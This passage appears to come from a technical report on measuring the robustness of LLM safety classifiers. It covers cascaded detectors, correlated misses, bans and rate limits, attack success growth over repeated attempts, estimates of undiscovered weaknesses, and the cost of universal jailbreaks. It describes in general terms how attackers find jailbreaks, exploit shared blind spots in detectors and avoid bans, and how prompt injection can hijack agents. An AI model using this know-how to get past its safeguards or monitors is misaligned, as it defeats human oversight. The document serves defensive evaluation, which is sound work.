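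Further attacks showed that reading input and output separately could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were combined. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. The system then cost about 50% more to run than the previous generation, so they put a cheaper detector in front and sent on only the exchanges it flagged.

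In the final version, the first detector is a linear probe, which calculates a score from the guarded model's internal activity while the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

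The team compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got a system to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The intervals in the table were calculated from the published counts, assuming that discoveries are independent.

| System | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per million queries (95% interval) | Relative compute overhead | Refusals in production |
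|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The detector's compute overhead clearly fell, to about 1% by Anthropic's figure, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the production version were only as robust as the previous generation, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time. The detector also wasn't the only thing that changed between rounds. The guarded model varied, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards for the last two systems.

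Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the first paper. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own last-generation system, and the drop from that to 0.05% is about a third.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The history of the two-stage cascade is a reason for caution. Its bounty participants hadn't found one either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The detector was the same, and the attackers had a larger budget. (How much effort a universal jailbreak takes to find is a separate measurement.)

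The same pattern appeared again in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Because the 99% figure measures recall against that one technique, it is good evidence that Anthropic closed that route but almost no evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a new one.

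### Layers that fail together

Developers often respond to imperfect recall by adding a second detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of attacks, and the system blocks whatever either one flags. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If they miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 5%.

Between these extremes, the combined miss rate is m² + φ × m(1 − m), where m is each detector's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their misses.

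| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 263 |
| 1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a small test, nearly triples the number of attacks that get through.

Testers can avoid assuming that two detectors miss attacks independently by measuring the second detector on the attacks that the first one missed. In a sample of red-teaming prompts from Sharma and colleagues, the attack success rate was 14% with the model's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The output classifier thus stopped three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had let through. Its recall on all the attacks could be much higher, but a developer deciding whether to add it as a second layer needs its recall on the attacks that the first layer misses.

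Detectors that share training data or a base model are likely to share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the linear probe and an external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers, although all were trained on the same kind of data. The probe and the small external classifier together also outperformed the pair of external classifiers. This supports combining detectors that work from different evidence, at least against the attacks in the test set. An adaptive attacker searches for cases that both detectors miss, so a low correlation on old attacks may not hold for new ones.

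Recall also depends on how the layers are arranged. A simple cascade blocks a request only if the first detector flags it and the second agrees. If each stage misses 5% of attacks, the cascade misses 9.75% when the errors are independent and 5% when they coincide. A second stage reduces false alarms and cost, but it can't catch an attack that the first stage missed, so the first stage needs a very low cut-off. In the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off so that the first classifier flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming.

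Some failures disable several layers at once. During the first bounty, a software fault let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) of output after the classifier had flagged it. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this fault. Measuring the correlation between detector scores would not have revealed the fault, which is a good reason to attack the complete product, not just its detectors.

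### Bans, rate limits and patches

Worst-case recall on a single query may be too strict a standard, because a real attacker has to find the weak spot first, and failed attempts leave evidence. Anthropic says of its public challenge that, in deployment, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers when it discovered a vulnerability. Rate limits would slow the search further.

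The reply is convincing for the search phase. Suppose the detector flags half of an attacker's attempts and the provider closes an account after ten flags. Each account then lasts about 20 attempts. The red-teamers who found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system made 198,000 attempts, which would use up nearly 10,000 accounts. Few attackers could get that many, but those who can develop the attack on another system wouldn't need to.

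Bans offer much less protection once an attack exists, because they depend on flags and a successful attack produces few of them. Suppose an attacker needs eight answers and the detector catches the attack method 10% of the time. If the eight verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so even poor recall per query gives the provider a fair chance of noticing. But if the detector cannot recognize the method, it will miss all eight requests for the same reason, and no ban will follow. Even if the detector does flag a request, the attacker may already have most of the answers.

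Harmless users also accumulate flags. If the refusals in production, 0.05% of requests, were all false alarms, a business that sent 20,000 requests would expect ten, enough for a ban in this example. A provider can set the ban limit as a share of requests or have a person review each case, but either choice gives an attacker more time.

A developer can only patch attacks it knows about. Participants in the public challenge had a reason to report their successes, because Anthropic paid four of them a total of $55,000. Someone who wants the harmful answers has a strong reason to keep a working attack secret. The new classifier for Fable 5 came after researchers reported a technique. Before that report, recall was presumably low against anyone else who knew the technique.

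How strict the measure should be therefore depends on the harm. If a single answer or agent action does the damage, single-query recall is the right measure, because bans and patches come too late. If the attacker needs a long series of answers, a better measure is the share of campaigns that the provider stops before they succeed. Testers can measure this share by running a red-team round with account rules, request limits and patching in force, alongside a round against the frozen detector. Some attackers in the first round should start with a finished attack, because the test would overstate how well bans work if everyone had to develop an attack from scratch.

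## How failure grows with repeated attempts

Bans and rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. How much protection that gives depends on how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rises with each further attempt. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the prompt injection results charted in Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at 100.

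The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the figures to a benchmark by Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Gray Swan collected attacks from expert red-teamers and kept those that had worked on several models. VentureBeat presents the same three figures as coding results, but the system card reports coding separately. In the coding tests, a different attacker program succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when the model used extended thinking.

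If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The first figure is close to the measured ASR, but the second is 36 points too high, probably because goals differ in difficulty. The first few attempts reach the easy goals and leave the harder ones. Among goals still unreached after ten attempts, the next 90 attempts succeeded at an average rate of about 0.65% per attempt.

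Newer models start from a much lower rate. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, on another benchmark. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate within 15 would be about 3%.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives each goal its own probability of success per attempt, p, and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. The parameters a and b set the shape of the distribution's curve between 0 and 1, and its mean is a/(a + b). The height of the curve at p is pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b). The beta function, B(a, b), is the area under pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, so dividing by it makes the total probability 1.

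ASR@N, the share of goals reached at least once in N attempts, then follows in three steps:

1. If attempts at a goal are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. Averaging over goals means multiplying (1 − p)ᴺ by the height of the curve and integrating from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − p)ᴺ raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the average is B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).
3. That average is the share of goals still unreached, so

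ASR@N = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

The model predicts that the next attempt will succeed on a share a/(a + b + j) of the goals that j attempts have failed to reach. This share shrinks as j grows because the remaining goals tend to be harder. When a = 1, the share of all goals reached within N attempts simplifies to N/(b + N). With b = 20, that is 4.8% for one attempt, 33% for ten and 83% for 100.

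For large N, the unreached share is close to C × N⁻ᵃ, where C is a constant that depends on a and b. This is a power law, so making ten times as many attempts divides the unreached share by 10ᵃ. That reduces the share by 90% if a is 1, but only by about 31% if a is 0.16, because many goals then have a chance very close to zero of being reached on any one attempt.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

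Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested how well this model forecasts. They sent 159 harmful requests from HarmBench to Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using three attacks. One randomly changed letters and capitalization, another used a trained model to add a suffix, and the third used a reasoning model to rewrite the request. They used two judges, which gave 12 combinations of attack, target and judge.

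For each combination, the team made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then drew 100 of those attempts and forecast from them alone. They chose a and b to make the observed numbers of successes as likely as possible. Their preferred forecast starts from the measured ASR at n attempts and uses the model only for the growth beyond it:

forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵃ

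For example, if ASR@100 is 60% and a is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 87%.

The forecasts missed the true ASR@1000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6.05 in the worst case. (The paper's introduction gives an average of 1.25, but the 12 published errors average 1.66.) A simpler method, which inserts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, missed by 12.04 points. It assigns zero chance of success to any request that had no successes in 100 attempts, so it forecasts too little growth. For random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The simpler method forecast 77.2% and the beta-binomial model forecast 89.4%.

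Some attacks gained more from repeated attempts than others, enough to change their ranking. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained suffixes worked more often than random letter changes on a single attempt, but the letter changes overtook them at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the letter changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%. A tester who picks the attack with the highest one-attempt success rate can therefore choose one that works less well for a persistent attacker.

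Feng and colleagues also invert the formula to estimate how many attempts it would take to reach a given ASR. For letter changes on Llama, they predicted that reaching 95% would take 466 attempts, and it took 484. Their formula implies that risk grows slowly when a is small, although they write that it grows quickly. For the suffix attack on GPT-4.1-mini, where a is about 0.16, raising the ASR from 75% to 95% would take more than 20 million attempts.

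The method is practical for routine use, and it works better with many goals than with many attempts at each. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of a was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. The average error is small, but the evidence is limited because the forecasts extend only tenfold and the targets are not frontier models. The attempts are also independent by design, whereas an attacker that learns from its failures doesn't have a fixed chance of success at each goal.

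### Goals that are out of reach

A Beta distribution with a and b above zero gives every goal some chance of success, so its forecast ASR always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. But some goals may be unreachable under a given attack, for instance because a filter blocks every form of the request. Feng and colleagues show that if a share π of goals is unreachable, the ASR levels off at 1 − π.

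The Opus 4.5 figures fit a split between easy goals and nearly impossible ones much better than they fit a Beta distribution. A Beta distribution fitted to the results at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, 22 points above the measured 63.0%. The same calculation is also too high for the other four models in the chart, by 3 to 12 points. Three figures aren't enough to tell whether the hard goals are impossible or just very hard. The table compares four assumptions, and every value below the first row is calculated from the assumption named in its row.

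| Assumption about the goals | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | – | – |
| All have a 4.7% chance | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Beta distribution fitted to the first two results | 4.7% | 33.6% | 85% | 99% | over 99% |
| 63% have a 7.5% chance, 37% have none | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 59% have a 7.9% chance, 41% have a 0.1% chance | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | 85% | 100% |

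The last two rows agree to within half a point up to 100 attempts, but at 10,000 attempts more than a third of the goals are still safe in one row and none are in the other. A curve fitted to the first 100 attempts therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them would take more attempts on the hard goals.

Repetition within the benchmark could also explain the slowdown. Gray Swan drew the attacks from a fixed pool, and if many of them rely on similar tricks, the hundredth attempt adds less than a new kind of attack would. In that case the ASR levels off because the different tricks in the pool have all been tried, and an attacker with new ones could still reach the remaining goals.

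Before extrapolating, it makes sense for testers to check their method by forecasting a result they already have. For Opus 4.5, a forecast based on the results at one and ten attempts is wrong at 100, so there is no reason to trust the same method at 1,000.

### Rival growth laws

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve even when every goal is reachable. The power law matches a pattern that Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 for random changes to a prompt. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that the power law can give way to much faster, exponential growth, depending on the hardest goals. The share of goals not yet reached follows a power law if the chance of success on an attempt can be arbitrarily close to zero, but if even the hardest goal has some minimum chance, that share eventually shrinks by at least that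 proportion with every attempt.

Halder and colleagues find this pattern when an attack inserts a computed string into the prompt. Under such an attack on Llama-3.2-3B, even the best-protected prompts got a safe response only about 90% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting no unsafe response in 50 attempts would be about 1 in 200. A stronger model stayed close to the power law under attack.

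*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both laws. In its model, the logarithm of the success chance roughly follows a bell curve across goals. Extremely hard goals are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the power law's exponent rises slowly with N. In measurements on small open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and it did not level off.

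| Growth law | Share of goals unreached after N attempts | Assumption about the hardest goals |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | C × N⁻ᵃ | Chances run down to zero as in a Beta distribution |
| Power law turning exponential | C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN) | Even the hardest goal has a minimum chance, which sets μ |
| No fixed power law | Falls faster than any fixed power of N | Logarithms of the chances follow a bell curve |

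Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the size of the test set. After enough attempts on a finite list of goals, only the hardest is left, and the probability that the attacker still hasn't achieved it falls exponentially with further attempts. For one small model, the effect began at about 100 attempts on a set of 400 prompts, and later on larger sets. An exponential phase can therefore appear without any change in the underlying law. This doesn't establish that Halder and colleagues saw the same effect, because Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks that optimise a string step by step.

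Forecasts from Biroli's law were more accurate than those from the Beta distribution, at least for these models. Biroli used data on up to 100 altered prompts to forecast the share of requests that would survive 10,000. The law's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta distribution's were off by 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. The main judge raised many false alarms. In a blind human audit of one model's responses, only 14% of those it had flagged were harmful. False alarms can also create an exponential phase, because they give even an unreachable goal a small chance of being counted as reached. But the methods ranked the same when Biroli repeated the comparison with a stricter judge.

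The Beta distribution underestimated the growth in failures over repeated attempts in Biroli's tests and overestimated it for Opus 4.5. Testers therefore can't treat its forecast as either an upper or a lower limit.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer may also need to forecast failures across millions of different requests, most of which arrive only once. For each request in a test, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the model is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is too small for the behaviour to show up in a few responses. They then extend the trend among the highest of these probabilities to a larger number of requests.

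As a simplified example, suppose that among 10,000 test requests, the hundredth-highest probability of failure is one in a million, the tenth-highest is one in 100,000 and the highest is one in 10,000. Sampling one response to each request would probably produce no failures. But the probability rises tenfold each time the rank falls tenfold, and if that pattern continues, the worst of a million similar requests would fail about once in 100 tries.

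The forecast assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test set, so it no longer holds if attackers discover a kind of request that the test set lacked. It suits a stable population of ordinary users better than attackers targeting the system's weakest point.

The headline robustness figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are measured at a fixed number of attempts, up to 200 for Opus 4.5 and 15 for Opus 5. They don't include forecasts of this kind, so a company that expects more attempts has to extrapolate itself.

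### Choosing N

The right N depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which tries millions of users once each, with a state attacker who tries thousands of variations on one target. ASR@N at a large N measures the state attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. For the phishing campaign, the one-attempt rate is more useful, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes.

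If 100 attackers each pick a goal at random from the Opus 4.5 benchmark and try once, the expected number of successes is 4.7 and the chance of at least one is 99%. One attacker who makes 100 attempts at a single random goal succeeds 63% of the time. The equal-chances formula overestimates the single attacker's success, but it is right for the 100 attackers because each one draws a new goal, which may be easy. Feng and colleagues derive the same result for a stream of requests that includes harmless ones. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, ten million requests a day contain about 100 attempts. At a one-attempt success rate of 0.2%, that would mean roughly one success every five days.

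Most providers face a mix of casual and persistent attackers. Suppose 90% of attackers give up after one attempt, 9% make ten and 1% make 100. With the Opus 4.5 rates, the share of attackers who succeed is 0.90 × 4.7% + 0.09 × 33.6% + 0.01 × 63.0%, or 7.9%. A provider could estimate the mix from its logs by counting attempts per account and goal. This count will be too low for attackers who use several accounts or practise on another system. Bans also lower the count by cutting attackers off, so the estimate will no longer apply if the provider relaxes them.

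Prompt injection complicates the count, because one hidden instruction on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. If 50,000 agents read the page and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 100. But that rate is an average over many different instructions, and the result depends on which one is on the page. An instruction that works half the time would hijack 25,000 agents, while one that never works would hijack none. For this reason, Biroli counts altered prompts separately from responses to each prompt, and agent testers have good reason to do the same.

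A success rate reported with a number of attempts also isn't necessarily an ASR@N. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. Like Conley and Chang's multi-turn rates, this is a share of attacks (here, those the model encountered), not the share of environments in which the attacker succeeded.

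The number of goals limits what a large N can show. In the system card's test of computer use, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an ASR of 0% after 200 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the benchmark. The other 200-attempt rates in that test, such as 14.3%, 28.6% and 92.9%, are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 goals. If so, and if those goals are a random sample of a larger population, the 95% upper bound on the share of that population that attackers could achieve within 200 attempts is 19%. Raising N to 2,000 would test the same 14 goals more thoroughly, but measuring how the model does on other goals would require adding more goals to the test.

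## What a search leaves unfound

A larger set of goals doesn't help if the red team never thinks of the attack that would achieve them. A red team is a detector of weaknesses in a system, and its recall is the share of them it finds. Reviewers can estimate a live detector's misses by sampling the transcripts it did not flag, but nobody has a list of undiscovered weaknesses to sample from. Testers have to infer the number of misses from the pattern of what they found.

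### Comparing two teams' lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that turn up in both. The method, capture–recapture, also works for two red teams. Suppose one team finds 40 weaknesses and another, working separately, finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, so its recall is about 50%. If its 30 weaknesses are half of the total, the system has 60. The teams found 50 different weaknesses between them, which leaves 10 unfound. For teams that find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses with m in common,

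estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The standard error here is about five, so the number unfound could be anything from none to about 20.

The estimate assumes that a weakness on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's. If both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, their lists overlap more than the formula assumes, and the estimate is too low. Suppose the system has 50 easy weaknesses and 150 hard ones. The first team finds 35 easy and 5 hard, and the second finds 28 easy and 2 hard. If the teams' finds are independent within each group, they will share about 35 × 28 / 50, or 20, of the easy weaknesses and almost none of the hard ones. The lists again have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common, so the formula still gives 10 unfound, when the true number is about 150.

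*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, compares attacks that a program assembled at random with attacks that an expert designed. Across ten combinations of model and type of harm, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93. The team concludes that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but didn't uncover different ones. Both sets drew on the same list of techniques, which makes the similarity less surprising, but two red teams that read the same papers will also share techniques.

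Capture–recapture also requires a rule for when two findings count as the same weakness. If the teams recognised only 10 of their 20 shared findings as duplicates, the estimated total would double to 120. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software random or altered inputs to make it crash. Its reasons are that duplicates are hard to identify and that the two searches aren't independent. Both problems apply to red teaming, so an estimate of 10 unfound is better read as "probably at least 10".

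### Planting weaknesses

A developer can estimate how many weaknesses a red team missed by planting several in a test copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. Suppose the team finds 16 of 20 planted weaknesses and 40 real ones. Its recall on the planted ones is 80%. If its recall on real ones is the same, there are 50 real weaknesses, 10 of them unfound. The Wilson interval for 16 out of 20 is 58% to 92%, so the number unfound could be between about 4 and 28.

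Planting known weaknesses to measure a team's recall doesn't require a second team. It tests the judge along with the attacks, because a team won't report a success that its judge fails to recognise. However, the method works only if the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones. If a team has found 40 real weaknesses and its recall on them is 40%, the system has 100 and 60 remain unfound.

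Software testers have a systematic version called mutation analysis. They make many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and count the faults that their tests miss. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that this count gives the best estimate of the defects left after testing. The argument relies on the coupling effect hypothesis, which holds that larger, more complex faults are linked to small ones, so tests that catch the small ones tend to catch the others. Even if the hypothesis holds, *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) treats the count as an ordinal measure, which can rank programs by their remaining defects but can't give the number of defects. In an AI system, a team that can find a planted gap in a filter might not find a subtle failure of the model's training.

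### The chance that the next test finds something new

Fuzzing researchers often use the Good–Turing estimate, which needs only one team's records. Suppose a red team runs 5,000 independent tests and sorts the successes by the weakness behind them. Thirty weaknesses turned up exactly once. If the team removes one test at random and looks for its finding among the other 4,999, the finding will be missing only if that weakness turned up once. This is true of 30 tests in 5,000, so the next test has a chance of about 0.6% of revealing something new. With f₁ for the number of weaknesses seen once and n for the number of tests,

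chance of a new finding ≈ f₁ / n

If each test hits a given weakness with probability p, the chance that the first hit comes right after n tests have missed it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of the n tests hits it is n × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The weakness therefore adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of weaknesses seen exactly once. For small p, p(1 − p)ⁿ and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ are almost equal.

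If none of the 5,000 tests finds a weakness, the estimate is zero, and the rule of three gives a safer upper limit of 0.06%. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery with AI, cites general error bounds of order 1/√n. For 5,000 tests, that is 1.4 percentage points before multiplying by any constants. These bounds hold for any mix of common and rare weaknesses, and the typical error is smaller.

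A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many weaknesses remain. It divides f₁² by double the number of weaknesses seen exactly twice. If 15 weaknesses turned up twice, at least 30² / (2 × 15) = 30 remain. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to collections of music, stresses that the result is a minimum. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses both estimates to check whether a catalogue of software vulnerability causes is complete. To pass, the catalogue must have an estimated chance of less than 5% that the next case falls outside it, and an estimate of less than one missing category.

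*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed treating software testing as a search for new species, so that testers can use estimates from ecology. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the Good–Turing estimate is the residual risk, the chance that an attacker discovers a vulnerability the tester missed. It doesn't measure how much harm that discovery would do. It also applies only to an attacker whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's, which is a severe restriction when the system will be online for months.

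### When the search adapts

Good–Turing assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, but a search that learns from feedback keeps changing it. Suppose that after 1,000 tests, ten weaknesses have each turned up exactly once, so the estimate is 1%. The attacker program then gets good results from one other weakness and spends the next 4,000 tests on it, much as the question-writing model in Perez and colleagues' experiment settled on one line of questioning. The estimate falls to 10/5,000, or 0.2%, although the team has learned nothing about the rest of the system. The estimate can also be too low when the search reaches an unexplored area. New weaknesses may then turn up once in 20 tests, while the estimate still mostly reflects the earlier, less productive tests.

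Böhme observed this adaptive bias during the first 48 hours of a run with AFL, a fuzzer that learns from feedback. The bias shrank as discoveries slowed, and in theory it disappears in a long enough run. A red team with a few days' access may stop well before the bias disappears.

One way around the problem is to count how often a fuzzer triggers any bug, old or new, as *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) does. This gives a well-defined rate, but it is more like an attack success rate (ASR) than an estimate of the bugs that remain unfound.

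*Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) counts each fuzzing campaign as one observation, as Kaur does for red teaming. A red team that counts this way could apply the Good–Turing reasoning to campaigns. If ten independent campaigns turn up 12 weaknesses that were each found by only one campaign, an eleventh should find about 12/10, or 1.2, new ones. The search can adapt within each campaign, as long as nothing carries over to the next.

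No published red-team test of a language model appears to have used capture–recapture or Good–Turing to estimate the weaknesses it missed. *ASPIRE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, borrows a diversity index from ecology, but the index describes the mix of weaknesses found and is insensitive to rare ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures, including discovery rate and novelty, but none estimates the weaknesses left unfound.

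*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses Good–Turing to analyse false statements, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate how many kinds of output a model has yet to produce. The second paper notes that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate. Red teams would have the same problem. If thirty attacks that each worked once exploited only ten weaknesses, with three wordings for each, no weakness would have turned up only once, and the estimate would drop from 0.6% to zero.

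### The price of a universal jailbreak

Testers can measure how much effort it takes to find one serious weakness instead of counting those that remain. For the leaderboard that FAR.AI published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues sorted jailbreak techniques, most of them public, into 67 building blocks that combine into more than 100 million variants. They tested 1,000 random variants and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer on flagship models from four companies, using requests that covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

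To save money, the team first tried each variant on eight requests per domain. If a variant worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
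|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 figures are the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. They exclude the cost of building the toolkit and apply to an attacker with no expertise. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker with the same tools would probably pay much less per jailbreak.

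Timm and colleagues also calculate a more elaborate price for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. This price discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming the jailbreak on about 100 requests. It comes to $102 to $206 per domain on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where neither search found anything on either model. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In the more elaborate calculation, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four priced domains, at $206.

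A stricter definition of "universal" should make a jailbreak harder to find, but it also lowers the elaborate price, because the confirmation test then needs fewer requests. The dollar figures are therefore a poor estimate of what an attack would cost, though they are good evidence of a large gap between models.

### What "none found" bounds

For the two models where no universal jailbreak was found, the $14,200 lower bound on the average cost of an attack comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the 95% upper bound on the share that would work is 0.3%. An attacker drawing variants in the same way would then need at least 333 tries on average, and FAR.AI converts a bound of this kind into dollars. A lucky attacker could pay far less than $14,200. Many attacks could also still work, since 0.3% of 100 million variants is 300,000.

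The bound is the same $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one model. Ten times as many failed variants would have raised the bound about tenfold without any change in the models.

The bound covers only attacks that this search would generate. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which they call "dynamic", because these cost too much to run at this scale. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an attack of this kind, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

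The search can also overlook jailbreaks because its judge misses some successful attacks. In a check against 600 human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. At those rates, a variant that works on 80% of requests would score about 62%, below the 75% threshold. It would have to work on about 98% to reach the threshold. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. This may partly explain why the search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four flagships. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's variants included ten for biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the judge must detect some kinds of success more reliably than others.

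Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks but argue that the comparison between models holds. The gap separating Grok and Gemini from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is large enough to support that argument. But the labelled responses from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came from older versions and included no confirmed jailbreaks. The judge's recall is therefore unknown for the two companies where it found no jailbreaks.

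### Expert hours

AISI measures the effort of finding a universal jailbreak by how long it takes an expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

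The time needed depends heavily on the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This figure doesn't belong to the earlier series, because the requests concerned hacking and the article doesn't call the attack universal.

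A single search is also a very small sample. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one search that succeeds after seven hours is compatible with an average search time of anywhere from about two to 277 hours. Under the same assumption, search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. AISI's case for a real improvement is stronger than this suggests, because a publicly known attack broke the first system, while breaking the second required a new one.

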